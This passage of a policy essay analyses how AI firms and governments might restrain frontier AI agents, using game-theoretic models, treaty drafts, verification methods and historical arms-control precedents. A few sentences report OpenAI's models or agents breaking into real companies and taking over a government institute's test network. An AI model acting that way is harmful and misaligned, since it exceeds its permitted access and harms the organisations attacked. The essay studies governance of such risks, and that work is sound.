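The six-week delay gains so little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers who cannot use the newest system carry on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are not independent, and all depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. They still suggest that even the legal waiting period would fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei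 aimed to gain in September.

Outsiders can't check the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to begin. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock-market listing in October. False statements to investors carry legal risks, so the company probably did postpone something.

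Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, WPXI reports, although some funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining a stock index. Holding back may hurt a firm less than the two-firm table implies, at least when the delay is short and the firm keeps selling its existing models. Anthropic gave up more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

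### Do firms want a rule or an advantage?

On a favourable reading, the companies are asking for the penalty in the two-firm table. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's argument that voluntary restraint is not enough, because a single company that ignores it could endanger the public. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments and wants a law that binds every frontier company. He also hopes for a "race to the top". When he hires people who chose Anthropic for a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could make holding back less of a disadvantage, but only for practices that applicants can see and care about.

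Critics see calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition produces bad results, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A year earlier, David Sacks had accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", though Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought its leaders were sincere. The founder of an AI video start-up, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), expects the proposed rules to shut out smaller companies.

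Both readings are probably right. A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer the version of the rule that burdens it least. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement, which calls for tools rather than limits. Anthropic's draft bill would have made the government prove danger in court, and the White House accord that both companies signed is unenforceable. But Amodei's second essay proposes exempting smaller companies, letting states pass stricter laws and keeping developers liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. It also proposes letting regulators block a model before its developer uses it internally. These terms would burden Anthropic and do little to keep start-ups out.

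Motives matter less if someone else sets the rules. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that any measure should avoid disadvantaging cautious laboratories or creating powers that a few companies could capture. Amodei prefers limits based on capabilities and safety to limits on compute. Such limits may be easier for companies to capture, because the expertise needed to judge capabilities is mostly inside the companies, whereas officials could count chips themselves.

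### Whether the public would accept the cost

Americans tend to choose caution when pollsters ask them to weigh it against speed. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. An Axios Harris poll that year found that 77% wanted companies to go slowly and get AI right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Such broad support would make it easier for Congress to pass a default ban, and riskier for a company to be seen breaking it.

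Both questions describe the downside as slower progress, which is easy to accept in the abstract. The bicycle-shop owner might tell either pollster that she favours caution and still object when the law makes her approve forty letters by hand. The same people would also bear some costs as savers. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. If a ban caused those shares to fall by a quarter and other shares didn't change, the whole market would fall by 10%, and someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in a broad fund would lose $10,000. Support would probably be lower if pollsters mentioned a loss of that size, but neither survey shows how much lower.

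## Getting countries to keep the rule

A government can fine or close a company that breaks a default ban, but no higher authority can force governments to comply. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. If either country deployed forbidden agents, other countries could only protest, stop trading with it, deploy their own or attack its data centres. An agreement between the two would therefore last only as long as both preferred to keep it.

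### Why confidence matters more than goodwill

In the earlier table of two firms, deploying alone was worth 4, so each firm did better by deploying, whether or not its rival did. But a state that deploys dangerous agents is also exposed to the danger, so it may value deploying alone at only 2. The other values stay the same.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
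| A deploys | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will show restraint with probability q, the expected value to A is 3q for restraint and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, for deploying. Restraint is therefore rational for A when q is at least 50%.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this situation a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes: both sides hold back, or both deploy. A government that sincerely wants mutual restraint will still deploy if it is only 40% confident that its rival will hold back. Friendly words do little to raise that confidence, because a government planning to cheat would say them too. Inspections can raise it, and shared evidence of danger can lower the value of deploying alone.

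*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a pause would serve a state's own interests. In its model, two states can either race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If they race, there is a 15% chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. The better choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a catastrophe would be.

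A simplified version with two evenly matched states shows the role of the last factor. For each state, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to finish first and gets 0.85 − 0.15C on average. If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C on average. A state that pauses alone gets −0.15C on average, because its rival's AI can ruin it too.

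| Cost of a catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
|---|---|
| 2 times | No confidence is enough |
| 3 times | About 81% |
| 5 times | About 52% |
| 10 times | About 27% |

Two governments with the same intelligence about each other could therefore make opposite choices because one takes the danger more seriously. In the full model, racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level. A pause becomes more attractive if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the follower keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is currently limited but growing as more people fear loss of control. They may overestimate what a pause achieves, since their model assumes that pausing removes the risk completely.

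President Trump's public statements suggest that he thinks winning the AI race would bring large gains and that AI poses little danger. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November, he repeated that whoever wins the race "wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", but adding that people have to watch it. (His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) A president who believes this would race even if he fully trusted China.

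### What an agreement has to settle

Drafts of an AI treaty go back at least to 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed recent draft is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). More than 200 prominent people backed a much shorter document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at its launch in September 2025. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and suggests examples such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a third arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage.

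| | MIRI draft | Red Lines call | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Uses and behaviours that governments would choose | Any AI project that a rival finds threatening enough |
| Who takes part | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | All governments | Any state able to carry out the threat |
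| Who checks | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Left to governments | National intelligence agencies |
| What violators face | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Left to governments | Cyberattacks, possibly rising to attacks on data centres |
| What members gain | Supervised use of AI chips | Left to governments | Only the rival's restraint |

The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Meta reports using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1, which is 38 times that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

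This rule is very different from Bengio's. It would stop his group from training a non-agentic Scientist AI at the scale of today's frontier models, but a company could still build an agent on an existing model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also concede that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would have to control how people run models, which is more invasive. OpenAI's models have now broken into real companies and taken over AISI's hardest test network, so such a model may already exist.

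The Red Lines call is closer to a ban on agents because it covers behaviour. A government can more easily support a ban on self-copying AI than a ban on most frontier research. But the call left the hard parts to a negotiation that has produced no agreement, less than four weeks before its deadline.

A treaty also needs a rule about who must join before it takes effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might gain a couple of years. The treaty should therefore bind neither country until both have ratified it, and should then bring in others quickly. Requiring a long list of countries to ratify it first would be risky. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not taken effect because several of the 44 named states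 that must ratify it have not done so.

Under the MIRI draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China would make the main decisions, and both would have to agree. This reflects the two countries' power, but it would let either one block an inspection of its own territory. The other would probably treat a refusal as a sign of cheating and might resume the AI race. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, provided it first gave up or disabled its large groups of AI chips, but that condition would be hard to enforce against a nuclear power.

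The draft offers countries benefits for joining, following the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which promises its members the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, and officials could approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. China would have to accept foreign inspectors, but would gain an equal vote and perhaps an end to American restrictions on its chip purchases. For smaller countries, access to approved agents would probably matter more than the right to train a frontier model.

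### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that feared a rival's AI project might damage it before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage would discourage everyone from starting such projects. They say this arrangement may soon exist between major powers, and deny that they are recommending attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to tampering with a rival's models, and finally to destroying data centres or chip factories.

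This approach is attractive because it needs no treaty and little trust. States have done similar things before. The United States and Israel reportedly used the computer worm Stuxnet to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

But Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an "observability problem", because rivals may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. It also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice, whereas here a state has to strike first, based on uncertain intelligence about a computer program. An attack that destroys a building may also leave the algorithms intact, and a finished model can be backed up elsewhere.

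The MIRI draft also includes sabotage and military force as a last resort against a country trying to build superintelligence. It at least defines the forbidden activity and requires the attacker to explain what would make the attack stop. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep that promise after missiles hit one of its data centres.

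### What inspectors can see

Inspectors could check large data centres with methods that mostly exist already.

| Method | Readiness | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Available now | Where the large data centres are |
| Records of chip production and sales | Available now | Roughly how many chips each country has |
| Joint monitoring of gates, fences and cameras | Feasible within two years, by a 2025 estimate | Whether anyone adds or removes chips |
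| Inspectors with physical access to the chips | Possible now, but intrusive | Whether the owner is training a model or running one |
| Tamper-resistant monitors built into chips | Needs new hardware | The same, with fewer visits |
| Chips that stop without a fresh licence | Needs new hardware | Nothing, but they could disable a violator's chips |

The estimate for joint monitoring comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which cites similar checks that American and Soviet negotiators agreed on for missile sites. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. The method works less well if a country has hidden some of its chips elsewhere, so Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to move its chips into declared facilities. This would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than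 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

That limit is low because even a few chips can complete a large run if given enough time. A run of 10²² operations takes 16 H100s about a week, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ would take them about two years. But better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year, by the draft's estimate. After two more years of research at that rate, the same chips could produce a model as good as today's 10²⁴ model in only 11 weeks. The draft therefore also bans such research, which is its least appealing part and the hardest to verify. Governments would interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers, but a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

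Hardware that blocks forbidden work could do more than inspectors who only report it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if an agreement relies on verification alone, a state can suddenly break it and gamble on winning the race. Locks on the chips would make that harder, but they are more prone to a catastrophic failure on one side than verification is. If one country secretly unlocked its chips, for example, its rival might be stuck with locked ones.

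None of this helps much with agents in use, which need far fewer chips than training does. An inspector could see that a data centre was running models but not know whether they were answering questions or hacking a foreign ministry. To find out, the inspector would have to read the models' inputs and outputs, including business secrets and military plans. A country could also show the inspector a chatbot, then connect the same model to an agent's scaffold a few hours later.

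Whether A meets the 50% condition can depend on how reliably inspectors detect violations. Suppose A is initially 40% confident that B is restraining, and inspectors never raise false alarms. If they would catch a secret training run 70% of the time, a clean report raises A's confidence to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 69%, so A should restrain. If they would catch forbidden agents only 30% of the time, a clean report raises it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), or about 49%, so A should still deploy.

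### Earlier bans

Bengio cited two precedents, nuclear power and human cloning. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities under it. Cheating is fairly easy to detect because a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, and making either usually requires large plants that can leave radioactive traces. Even so, inspectors needed other governments' intelligence to find undeclared work in Iran and North Korea.

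Governments are also tempted to cheat, since a bomb can protect them from invasion. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it stop. The treaty probably still kept the number of nuclear states much lower than it would have been. That counts as a success in limiting nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues argue that even one superintelligence built outside the rules would be too dangerous to allow.

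Countries could not agree on a binding treaty against human cloning, so in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning under their own laws. A clinic could hide an attempt far more easily than a government could hide a uranium plant, yet nobody has ever shown that a cloned baby exists. There is little to gain from cheating, since a cloned child would give no army an advantage and cloning often fails in animals (Dolly the sheep was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs). AI agents bring in money from the first day, so the cloning precedent is not very reassuring for a rule against them.

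The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the most worrying comparison. It has no inspectors, and the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. The programme tempted Soviet officials partly because they suspected that the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors might have reduced that suspicion, but the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001 because it thought the checks would expose secrets without catching cheats.

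By contrast, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 has ended almost all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It took effect once 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Members restricted trade with outsiders, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Companies could sell substitutes, so cheating saved them little money.

Violations of the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-depleting chemicals, could also be detected in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that levels of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were falling more slowly than expected. They later traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China, and emissions then dropped sharply. Air sampling can't detect a forbidden AI agent. But substitutes could help with AI as they did with these chemicals, because a ban on agents would be much easier to keep if a non-agentic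 system could do most of an agent's work.

Autonomous weapons, which can attack without an operator's approval, are the closest match to agents, and governments have discussed them at the UN for more than a decade. In November 2026, a week of talks in Geneva ended with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but no promise that it will be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

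CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains that the talks work by consensus among 128 parties, so any one of them can block an agreement. The countries best able to build the weapons therefore decide how strict the rules will be. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

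Countries would be tempted to cheat because a drone that needs no operator can react faster and keep working when an enemy jams its radio. Cheating would also be hard to detect. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. A drone that waits for an operator's approval one day may attack by itself the next, after a change of settings like the one the bicycle-shop owner made when she turned off her agent's approvals.

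### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither country bans agents that have not been shown to be safe. China has required security assessments and registration for many public generative AI services since 2023, so it already has some way to check products before release. But those rules deal largely with content, and they do not cover systems that a company or ministry uses only internally.

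During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). China's foreign ministry confirmed both points (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

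Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so it is still unclear whom the other side should call when using the channel (ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*). Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should also help the two countries share good practice in testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). That could be useful because governments that trust the same tests are more likely to agree about the danger.

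Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", the closest thing so far to a joint rule on agents. But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Nobody has defined a major action or said how either side would check compliance. Seven weeks earlier, the US defence secretary had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, Frudd reports.

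The United States is trying to keep its lead in chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy, and its sale requires a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry.

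In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A training run that took 90 days in Tennessee would take about three and a half years at the Chinese site. This comparison covers only two sites, so it is weak evidence about the countries' total capacity. Even 7% of the Tennessee site's capacity could run a great many agents.

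Export controls give the United States a longer lead, so it could pause for a while with less fear of losing. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count than chips from a few well-known suppliers. The controls might be most valuable as something to trade away. The United States could offer China better chips on condition that they stay in jointly monitored data centres, though Greer has called such chips "crown jewels" and kept them out of the September talks.

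### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to start with easier promises. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought leaders and AI companies together for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers who signed it promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and set up ways to interrupt those models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signers will also publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including possible losses of control.

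Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, among them France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, even though the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The shared repository could still help a later treaty by giving governments the same evidence to debate.

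Two weeks later, at a meeting in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press for it. The UN has a new 40-member scientific panel to assess AI's effects, and it planned its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July (Gokmen, 2026, *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay*). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a binding framework within a year very unlikely.

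### Whether agreement is possible

A pessimist can point out that agents combine the worst features of the earlier cases. They are at least as tempting as nuclear weapons, because they are useful to businesses as well as armies, and about as easy to hide as a biological weapons laboratory. The country in the lead believes that winning matters more than the danger, and its rival has little reason to accept inspections that might keep it in second place. Each could also suspect the other of secretly running agents without ever being able to prove it. Even if the two started serious negotiations, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 27 during three years of talks, at the rate in the MIRI draft, so the negotiated limits would be out of date before anyone signed.

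Rivals have agreed to intrusive checks before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years. An AI agreement could begin with two countries, and most of the chips it had to track would come from a few companies. Each government could join purely out of self-interest. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, so an American president has a reason to restrain them even if China does nothing.

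Beliefs about the danger can also change quickly. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, but five months later countries adopted a convention that requires early warning of nuclear accidents. A serious accident with agents might have a similar effect in Washington and Beijing, and Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly so that leaders would have something ready to negotiate from. They also suggest working up to the draft's terms in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The September agreement on an incident channel could be an early stage if both sides report their own accidents through it.

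The optimistic case is convincing for a limit on very large training runs, which each side could check well enough to pass the 50% mark. It is much weaker for a ban on agents built from models that both countries already have. Each government would probably have to enforce that ban at home, and could give the other some evidence that it was doing so by opening its regulator's records and letting foreign experts repeat its safety tests. AI agents used by militaries and intelligence services would be almost impossible to check, so a treaty that covered them would depend on defectors, spies and each government's fear of losing control of its own systems.
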